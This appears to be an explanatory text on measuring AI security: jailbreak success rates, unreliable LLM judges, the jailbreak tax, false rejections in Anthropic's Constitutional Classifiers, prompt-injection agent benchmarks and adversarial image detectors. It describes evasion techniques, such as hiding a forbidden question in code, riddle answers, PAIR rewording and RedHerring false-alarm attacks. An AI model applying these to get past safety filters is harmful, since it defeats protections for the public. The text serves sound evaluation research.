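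The correction can also fail for a good judge if its error rates were measured on a different test. Suppose the HarmBench classifier gives an ASR of 10% on a new system. With the 16% FPR measured on Gao's replies, the formula gives about −7%, which is impossible. The classifier's FPR is almost certainly lower on the new system.

Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that report too many successes, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision (the share of its reported successes that are real). This lowers the HarmBench classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. It leaves Qwen2.5-7B at about 8% because, as Gao acknowledges, it removes false successes but doesn't restore missed ones. Precision also falls when real successes are rare. If the HarmBench classifier's error rates stayed the same on a system with a true rate of 5%, it would report about 20%, and multiplying by the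 old precision would lower that only to 17%.

*Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, covers prediction-powered inference, which combines many automated verdicts with a few human ones. Suppose an automated judge reports an attack success rate of 30% on 10,000 replies. On a random 200 of those replies, humans count 25% as successful attacks and the judge counts 31%. The judge is 6 points too high on the sample, so the tester subtracts 6 points from 30% and reports 24%. This method doesn't divide by a small number, and the human labels come from the test they are meant to correct. With a poor judge, however, the result is barely more precise than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone.

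### What audits of judges have found

Some small judge models miss nearly every successful attack. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 replies and the same guide for marking each one as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On 900 replies from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B marked none as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them. Most of the replies were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Of the 128 replies that Gemini marked as compliance, Llama marked 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal.

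Bin Safi suspects that these judges react to style, but did not test this directly. The guide gave fiction and educational overviews as typical forms of evasion, and many jailbreaks ask for harmful content in those forms. Leaving out these three small judges narrowed the gap, but across four sets of replies the highest compliance rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, found that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the ASR they gave the same models.

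A small judge can also do well. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B and GPT-4 gave very similar ASRs on replies from two models. In Bin Safi's test, the same version of Mistral-7B recognised only 2 of the 152 replies that Gemini had marked as compliance. The marking guide may explain much of the difference, but the two studies also used different replies, and Bin Safi did not try a guide without an evasion category.

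Style can mislead judges even when the harmful content is unchanged. Gao took harmful replies that the chat-model judges had correctly flagged and began each with a sentence that apologised and declined to help. This flipped between 39% and 88% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The added sentence flipped only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, but an attack that used the classifier's internals flipped 21 of 30 verdicts.

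In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that judges often count too many successes. They ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for more than 6,000 replies. When half the replies were harmful and half harmless, four specialised judges did little better than chance. One was the HarmBench classifier, which was right about 90% of the time in Gao's audit and 88% in one of Mu's tests. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

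The scores are low partly because Schwinn and colleagues, to save labelling effort, kept only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the easy refusals, so "little better than chance" describes how judges perform on difficult cases, not on a whole test.

These difficult cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts, since the judge can make a mistake on each reply. If the FPR is 1% and mistakes are independent, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. One attack that Schwinn and colleagues tested retries a request with small random changes up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of any attack before they multiplied ASR by the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards. They advise testers to collect several flagged replies for each request, since a single one is weak evidence that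 the model complied.

Mu got more encouraging results from testing six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The JADES team built the first set, which may have helped JADES, but it also came first on the second set, which a rival judge's team built.

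Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when most attacks fail. The second set had 330 replies and 73 real successes, so a judge that labelled every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that this judge found 55 of the 73 real successes and added 30 false ones. Its ASR would have been 26%, close to the true 22%, because the false successes partly offset the missed ones, even though more than a third of the successes it reported were wrong. On another system, these errors might not offset each other.

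Judges are also better on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting explicit violence. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they already used. This is a problem for developers with unusual rules.

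### Requests that were never harmful

Even with a perfect judge of compliance, the ASR is misleading if the test requests are harmless, as many were in the study by Chu and colleagues discussed earlier. They concluded that jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded on more than 80% of requests about political activities, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. But by Chouldechova and colleagues' count, only one of the ten requests clearly violated the policy and seven were borderline. A model that followed the policy perfectly could therefore have answered two to nine of them, and would be scored with an ASR of 20% to 90%.

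Harmless requests in a test set can also hide differences between systems. Suppose 30 of 100 test requests are harmless, every system answers them, and each answer counts as a successful attack. A system that complies with 10% of the harmful requests will have an ASR of 37%, and one that complies with 1% will have an ASR of about 31%. The second system complies with a tenth as many harmful requests, but its ASR is only about six percentage points lower. Its developer could get the ASR below 30% only by making the system refuse harmless requests.

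One remedy is to drop any request that the model answers without an attack. Bin Safi began with 100 requests that a model had refused when asked plainly. This measures what the jailbreak adds, but it is a poor way to measure the model's safety because it excludes dangerous requests that the model answers without a jailbreak, which are serious failures. To measure safety, it is better to check each request against a written policy.

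### Answers that are no use

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) showed that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning that the model did not refuse but said little of substance. As Mu describes it, the paper's StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal a score of zero. It rates any other reply on how specific and how convincing it is, then combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. A similar scoring method produced the drop from 96.0% to 2.7% for the translation jailbreak described earlier.

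A specific and convincing answer may still be wrong. Few people can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, and a language model may not know either. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. They made the models refuse in three ways:

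- They instructed the model not to answer questions on the subject.
- They trained the model to refuse such questions.
- They reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own safety training. As a control, they also reworded them to be about unicorns and magic potions, in case the strange wording alone made the problems harder.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

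$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, so a refusal lowers the success rate but does not raise the jailbreak tax.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems it was given. PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewording the request, cut that accuracy by as much as 91%, to about 8%. Adding an instruction to answer the forbidden questions caused no loss, so teaching the model to refuse had not damaged its mathematics. On the bomb and drug problems, PAIR and a related attack got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

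Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. Reports should therefore combine the two by giving the share of attempts that yield a correct answer. An attack that gets an answer on 99% of attempts, with 8% of those answers correct, yields a correct answer about 8% of the time. One that gets an answer on only half of attempts, with 90% correct, yields a correct answer 45% of the time.

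They also found that the tax was about as high for larger models as for smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) instead found that the tax shrank as models became more capable. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions, and the tax on Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort was very small under nearly all the attacks. The tax tended to persist on tasks that needed more reasoning, and in early tests it was also substantial when the model worked as an agent. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the filters on Anthropic's current products, but at least one known attack does so with no meaningful tax. The study advises developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

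Whether wrong answers should count as successes depends on what the test is for. Schwinn and colleagues told their annotators to judge whether the model had tried to comply, so malicious code that would not run still counted. This rule makes sense for testing whether safety training holds, but it overstates what a criminal would gain.

### What to report about the judge

Bin Safi, Gao and Chouldechova and colleagues all make recommendations for reporting. Together they ask for at least the following:

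- the exact version of the judge and the full text of its marking guide
- the number of replies the judge put in each category, which costs nothing and would have exposed the judge that found no compliance in 900 replies
- the judge's error rates on human-labelled replies from the same test, separately for each system and each attack
- the source of the test requests and how they were filtered
- the share of replies that complied and the share that were not refusals

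The last item matters because small changes to the marking guide can affect the shares of non-refusals and compliant replies very differently. Some models, when asked how to steal card data, explained how to protect it. Bin Safi counted such replies as evasions instead of refusals, which raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points. That decision and two others raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, while compliance rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%.

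Human labels are expensive and inconsistent. Bin Safi's annotators agreed with each other on 85.0% of one sample and 78.9% of another. Two people who checked 80 of Gao's altered replies disagreed about five, and in two of those cases one of them was misled by the same apology that misled the automated judges. Annotators may also lack the expertise to assess a bomb design, in which case they can only judge whether it looks plausible.

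Cost is the easier part to answer, because a tester can estimate a judge's error rates from a sample. If humans identify 100 real successes and the judge catches 90, its estimated true positive rate is 90%, plus or minus about 6 points. When successes are rare, a random sample will contain too few of them, so the tester should label extra replies that the judge flagged. The tester should also label some unflagged replies to find successes the judge missed.

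More detailed marking guides can reduce inconsistency. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that they lacked criteria specific to each request. Writing separate guidelines for every question reduced the variance between evaluators by at least 76%. Reporting results from several automated judges takes less work. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of a defence against jailbreaks, does this because its judges often disagreed on individual replies. Reporting several judges' results shows readers how much the result depends on the judge, although several judges can share the same mistake.

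Some red teams only want to show that a system can be made to do something dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt these teams from most of these demands, because such teams are not estimating a rate. A single example is enough, and a person can check it by hand.

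## False rejections, the price of a low success rate

Most defences that screen inputs score each one for how suspicious it looks and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold. Even with a flawless judge, a test measures the attack success rate (ASR) only at the threshold the operator was using. Moving the threshold changes both the ASR and the number of users refused. The threshold and any other settings that affect refusals make up the defence's operating point.

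### From scores to a curve

A tester can work out the results for every threshold from a single run. She puts attacks and legitimate requests through the defence and records their scores. Suppose ten attacks score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. Of twenty legitimate requests, five score 0.75, 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and the other fifteen score below 0.20. For each threshold, she counts the attacks that score below it and the legitimate requests that score at or above it.

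| Refuse at or above | Attacks that pass | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 0.40 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 0.20 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

Plotting one column against the other gives the curve. It is the ROC curve turned upside down, because it shows the attacks that pass instead of those caught.

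Researchers often reduce the ROC curve to a single number, the area under it (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input. In the example, the attack scores higher in 185 of the 200 pairs, so the AUC is 92.5%. Despite the high AUC, an operator who can tolerate refusing only 5% of legitimate requests would still let 30% of the attacks through.

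The single-run method also assumes that the attacks stay the same. A real attacker can keep changing an input until its score drops below the threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests its detector of unsafe requests to language models against an adaptive jailbreak. The jailbreak succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to one model and 47 of 50 to another, and the detector flagged none of them. The attacker had tried only to stop the model refusing, not to lower the detector's score. As the paper explains, AUC describes how well a detector ranks a fixed set of inputs, so a detector can have a good AUC and still miss attacks at the threshold in use.

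### Detectors of adversarial images

In the mid-2010s, researchers repeatedly failed to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so some tried to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

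Some of the detectors failed even before the attacker tried to evade them. Two caught about 98% of altered digits, but to catch 70% of altered photographs they had to reject 40% of clean ones. Their inventors had not claimed that they worked on photographs. A third detector ran a chain of tests and rejected an image if any one test did. Its inventors reported that the first test caught 80% of attacks with no false rejections. Carlini and Wagner found that, against a stronger attack, this test caught 62% of altered digits and rejected 37% of clean ones. False rejections add up across the tests, and the whole detector rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean photographs.

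Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector. They usually searched for a slightly altered image that the classifier would mislabel and the detector would accept. The two detectors that had caught 98% of altered digits now caught none, and the changes had to be only about 10% larger than before. The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and rejected images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed to evade it. A second attack, which had to fool many random versions of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time.

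They advise researchers not to report a detector's accuracy alone. On equal numbers of clean and altered images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and rejects no clean images is 60% accurate, and so is one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of the clean images. They ask researchers to report at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false rejection rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

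Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a way to check claims about a detector's robustness without attacking it. He counts a detector as robust on an image only if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the perturbation budget. Rejecting the clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects every image is not robust on any of them.

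He proved that anyone who had a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ could use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$, with no option to reject:

1. Show the detector an image that an attacker has changed by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts. There is at least one, because the clean original is within range.
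3. Use the label of the image that the search finds. This image is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, so a robust detector must have labelled it correctly.

The search would take far too long to be practical. But Tramèr knew of no way to make classifiers much more robust by using more computing time, so he treats a detection claim as suspicious if it implies a classifier far better than any in existence. To test published claims, he adds up a detector's false rejections, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes, and subtracts the total from 100%. One detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of managed 10% against changes half as large. Claims for 12 of the 14 detectors he checked implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. He could not use papers that reported only an AUC, because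 it gives no useful limit on the errors at any particular threshold.

Reporting has improved since then, though unevenly. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) criticises a detector from a prominent 2018 paper because it was tested only on adversarial examples. A detector that flagged every image would have scored perfectly on that test. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold on clean images, aiming to reject 2% of them, and then tests the detector on new images. *Learning to Verify* (2026) allows 5% and attacks each detector through its own score. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

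Other papers emphasise summary figures. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares attacks mainly by AUC, although it also tests an attacker who knows about the detector. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports accuracy and AUC of mostly 98% to 99% against six attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If half the test images were clean, a detector with 98% accuracy could still reject 4% of the clean images.

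Even a false rejection rate of 2% would be high for a busy service, because it would mean refusing 20,000 of every million clean images. The security problems also remain. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of defences that adaptive attackers later broke, including all 13 in one re-examination. It concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work at scale.

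### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures for both attack success and false rejections for a defence of its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two filters to a language model. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all the questions someone would need to ask to build, say, a chemical weapon.

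For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had chosen thresholds that favoured robustness, and they call the resulting refusal rates impractically high.

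They also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system. An unrestricted model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and Claude's ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the filter on requests cut the attack success rate to 2%, and adding the filter on replies cut it to 0.5%. The 16% is probably so low because many attackers had reworded the questions until they were no longer very harmful.

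Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false rejections. One limit was that the filters could add no more than half a percentage point to the false rejection rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They tested this version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds they had left out of the training data.

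| System | Result against attacks | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% refused |
| Improved version, same subjects | Lower ASR than the prototype on replayed prompts | About 1.74% refused |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | ASR of 86% without filters, under 5% with them | 0.38 points more refusals |

The first row's result against attackers and the last row's refusal rate describe different defences. Nobody in the bounty programme attacked either of the improved versions. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could easily be 0.2 or 0.5 points. The last system increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

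Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked the earlier design and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a piece of computer code for the model to reassemble, or ask the model to answer in riddles that looked harmless without the question. They replaced the two filters with one that reads the request and reply together. To save computing, they then put a less computationally demanding check in front of it. In the final version, this check uses the model's own internal calculations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the filter.

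| System | Serious flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and reply read together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| With a cheap first check | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

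A serious flaw here is a jailbreak that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The number of flaws per 1,000 queries is not an ASR, because an attacker may need many queries to develop one jailbreak. The counts are also too small to rank the systems with confidence. If flaws turn up at random, one flaw in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the other three rates. The testers also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools did find universal jailbreaks for the third system.

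Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of this drop must come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, training or traffic, because the older design in their own table refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final version is still clearly better than the older design on the measured figures. It refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, but it needs much less computing than the third system and perhaps has fewer flaws.

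The reduction in computing is much clearer. The 3.5 in the table is relative to the computing used by the older filters, not by the model itself. If the older filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run Claude, as in 2025, the new ones would add less than 1%.

### Whose requests to count

Real traffic isn't labeled as harmful or harmless. Some of the 0.05% of requests that were refused may have been genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, and refusing those was correct. The false rejection rate is therefore probably a little lower than the refusal rate, but people would have to read the refused conversations to find out by how much.

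An average over all traffic also hides large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons filters on several kinds of legitimate request.

| Source of requests | Requests the filters blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without filters |
| MMLU chemistry (exam questions) | 1.5% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% on top of the model's own refusals |
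| GPQA chemistry (very difficult questions) | 26.05% |

The highest rate is nearly 70 times the lowest, for the same filters at the same thresholds. If 1% of users asked only questions like those in GPQA and had 26% of them refused, the overall rate would still be 0.38% if everyone else had about 0.12% refused. Most customers would then rarely notice the filters, but research chemists would find the system much less useful. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters generally refused fewer harmless questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones are not good enough at chemistry.

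Two defences with the same false rejection rate on general conversations can still differ in how many harmless requests they reject in a specialised field. Cunningham and colleagues set several filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a set of general conversations. A check based on the model's internal calculations, which takes little compute, stopped almost as many jailbreaks as a full language model acting as a filter, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Comparing only the ASR at the WildChat setting would not have revealed that difference.

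Over-refusal tests use requests that sound dangerous but are not. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of them, such as how to "kill" a Python process, meaning stop a program. It pairs them with 200 requests that a model should refuse, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 machine-written prompts. Such sets are good for finding mistakes and comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will meet a refusal. When Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds, they allowed the filters to add ten times as many refusals on OR-Bench as on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

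System cards have used both kinds of measure. OpenAI's 2024 card for o1 included results on XSTest, and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave refusal rates for harmless requests as well as results for harmful ones. It matters whether such figures cover the model alone or the whole product. On the WildChat chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%, so a card that covered only the model would have left out almost half of the refusals a user would see.

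### When the agent has a job to do

An agent can fail at a user's task without refusing it. A defence against prompt injection might delete a sentence the agent needed, or stop it using the right tool. One common defence makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside text, but this fails if the user's request is "do whatever the email asks".

Testers therefore count completed tasks. AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, gives agents 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking, and hides hostile instructions in the material they read. It reports the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed properly during an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

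Suppose an undefended agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without an attack and 50 under attack, and attackers achieve their goal in 40 of the 100 attacked tasks. With a defence that abandons the task at the first sign of a hostile instruction, the agent might still complete 80 tasks without an attack but only 5 under attack, with attackers succeeding once. The defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 1% without affecting users who aren't attacked, but it also lets anyone who can put a suspicious sentence in front of the agent stop it from working.

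Other defences make a system less useful even when nobody is attacking it. In 2025 researchers tested CaMeL, which writes a program from the user's request alone and prevents outside text from changing its steps. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Whether a loss of seven percentage points is acceptable depends on the job, but the operator can at least see how large the loss is.

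### Attacks that aim for a false alarm

An attacker may want the defence to reject an input. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) imagines a website where a classifier looks for hate speech and a detector looks for posts that someone has altered to fool the classifier. When the detector raises an alarm, a human moderator checks the post. The attack sets off the detector but leaves the classifier's answer correct. If this happens often enough, the moderators may stop trusting the detector, or the company may remove it.

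The attack first removes each word in turn to find the one that matters most to the classifier. It then uses a language model to suggest words that would fit next to it, and looks for one that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's answer. If none works, it adds the most promising word and moves on to another place in the text. The attacker needs to see both systems' confidence scores, but not their internals.

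Rusert tested this on three detectors, using news stories and film reviews. The share of texts that the detectors correctly did not flag fell by an average of 39 percentage points for two of them and 62 for the third. False positives rose most on a set of short film reviews, where one detector's rate went from 12.6% to 92.3%. Rusert's table of false positive rates lists 79.7% for this case, which is the increase rather than the resulting rate. Most of the other entries in the table also match the increases.

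RedHerring would count as a complete failure under an ordinary ASR, because it is not designed to make the classifier wrong. The classifiers became 3 to 8 points more accurate on average, because the attack rejects any word that would cause a misclassification.

Rusert counts these alarms as false because the classifier still gets the right answer, so the moderator has nothing to correct. One could argue that they are not false, since someone has altered the text. Three volunteers who read 40 of the altered texts agreed with the detector only 41% of the time, compared with 67% for texts altered by a conventional attack and 87% for unaltered ones. The study was small, and the volunteers often disagreed with each other. It also measured agreement on single texts, so it can't show whether moderators would abandon a detector.

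As a defence, Rusert suggests ignoring the alarm when the classifier is very confident, because conventional attacks usually lower its confidence. On the news stories, this cut one detector's false alarms from about 65% to 17%, but raised the share of conventional attacks it missed from about 3% to 11%. An attacker who knew about the rule could also look for words that make the classifier slightly less confident, so that the alarm is not ignored.

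### Usability or security?

Some people would say that false rejections are a usability problem and that a security test should measure only whether attacks succeed, since a system can stop attacks even if it also rejects legitimate requests. On this view, the security team should report the ASR and leave false rejections to the product team.

No principle of security determines how many refusals are too many, and a company might reasonably accept more of them to prevent chemical weapons than to prevent rude jokes. The attack success rate (ASR) of a filter that refuses 44% of traffic also accurately describes what attackers achieved.

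Security engineers have long treated availability, meaning that legitimate users can use a system when they need it, as part of security. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues includes loss of availability among attackers' goals. For example, a vandal might plant a suspicious sentence in a shared document to cause false rejections, so that nobody's AI assistant will read it.

False rejections also affect whether anyone uses the defence. Cunningham and colleagues write that even the 2025 system's 0.38% refusal rate, together with the extra computation it needed, made it less practical to deploy. If a company switches off its filters because customers complain, its ASR returns to the unguarded model's, which was 86% in the chemical-weapons test.

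## How noticeable a changed image is

An attacker can raise the attack success rate (ASR) against an image classifier by changing the image more. Papers on such attacks usually call the changes "imperceptible". The word covers three separate claims: that the change is small, that the image still shows what it showed before, and that a viewer notices nothing odd.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. If someone digitally repaints the wall behind a sofa, thousands of pixels change a lot, but the image still shows a sofa and nobody gets suspicious, because walls come in many colours. A green lizard recoloured bright red is still a lizard, but it looks wrong. If someone erases a tiny nodule from a chest X-ray, the change is small and a doctor who has never seen the original may notice nothing, but the image now shows a healthy lung. A classifier that answers "healthy" is then correct,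 which is the same problem as in the cat-and-dog example, but with far fewer pixels changed.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, leave size out of their definition altogether. They study unrestricted attacks, which may recolour or redraw an image with no limit on how far a pixel moves. The classifier must have labelled the original correctly, and three things must then be true of the altered image:

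- People give it the same label as the original.
- The classifier gives it a different label.
- People's average rating of how modified such images look is within a stated tolerance of their average rating for unaltered images.

Checking the first and third conditions takes human viewers, who cost money. Most researchers limit or measure the size of the change instead.

### Norms and similarity scores

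A perturbation budget usually limits a norm, which is a formula that reduces all the pixel changes to one number. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, the two most common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, while the L2 norm combines the changes to all the pixels. Suppose we change a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, in two ways.

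| Change | L-infinity | L2 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 4 steps brighter | 4 | 896 | 36 dB |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 255 | 255 | 47 dB |

The second change is 64 times as large as the first by the L-infinity norm, but less than a third as large by the L2 norm. Many viewers would miss both changes. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel can make both norms very large, because brightness changes sharply at edges, yet nobody would notice the shift. The norms also don't depend on where in the picture a change falls, although people see noise more easily in a clear sky than in gravel.

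The last column is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. It is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the average squared change per pixel, and a higher value means a closer match. For images of the same size, PSNR is the L2 norm on another scale, so a paper that reports both gives the same information twice. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, found a rank correlation of exactly −1.0 between the two.

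The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images window by window. For matching windows $x$ and $y$ with average brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The first pair of brackets on each line compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The final score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the two images are identical.

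Unlike the norms, SSIM partly accounts for the background. With the usual constants, random noise of 4 steps up or down gives an SSIM of about 0.79 in a flat sky and about 0.99 in coarse gravel (a standard deviation of 30 steps), while the norms and PSNR are the same for both. The sky should score lower, because noise is easier to see against a flat background, but hardly anyone would see noise of 4 steps in either place, so 0.79 is a poor guide to how noticeable it is. SSIM also drops when the picture shifts slightly. Researchers often calculate it on brightness alone, which can miss much of a change in colour, and averaging can hide a small, obvious patch in a large picture that is otherwise unchanged.

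LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a neural network trained on photographs and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. A lower score means the images are more similar. Its developers tuned it to match people's judgements of similarity, so it usually handles shifts and textures better than simpler measures do. It is less reliable on distortions unlike those it was tuned on, and because it is a neural network, an attacker can search for noticeable changes that still score low.

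All of these measures compare the altered image with the original, which a viewer seldom has. A photograph that the attacker has redrawn from scratch may score badly and still look genuine. An unaltered photograph with a watermark would score perfectly, but people may think it has been altered, so Fazlija and colleagues removed such photographs from their test set.

### Success at each budget

An attack's ASR depends on the budget, so the ASR at one budget doesn't show how well the attack works at others. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured ASR at three budgets in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their attack alters a picture so that a commercial model describes it as a different picture chosen by the attacker. They can't see inside the commercial models, so they compute the change on open image models and rely on it working on the commercial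 ones too. The table compares their attack, M-Attack-V2, with its predecessor under L-infinity budgets of 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255.

| Target | Attack | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | M-Attack | 24% | 75% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | M-Attack-V2 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack | 9% | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% |
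| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack | 4% | 23% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% |

Tested only at 16 steps on Grok, the two attacks would look nearly equal, but at 4 steps the newer one succeeds more than twice as often. Astra might seem fairly safe if tested only at 4 steps, but would not at 16. On Grok and Astra, the newer attack with 8 steps does slightly better than the older one with 16, but on Gemini it does worse.

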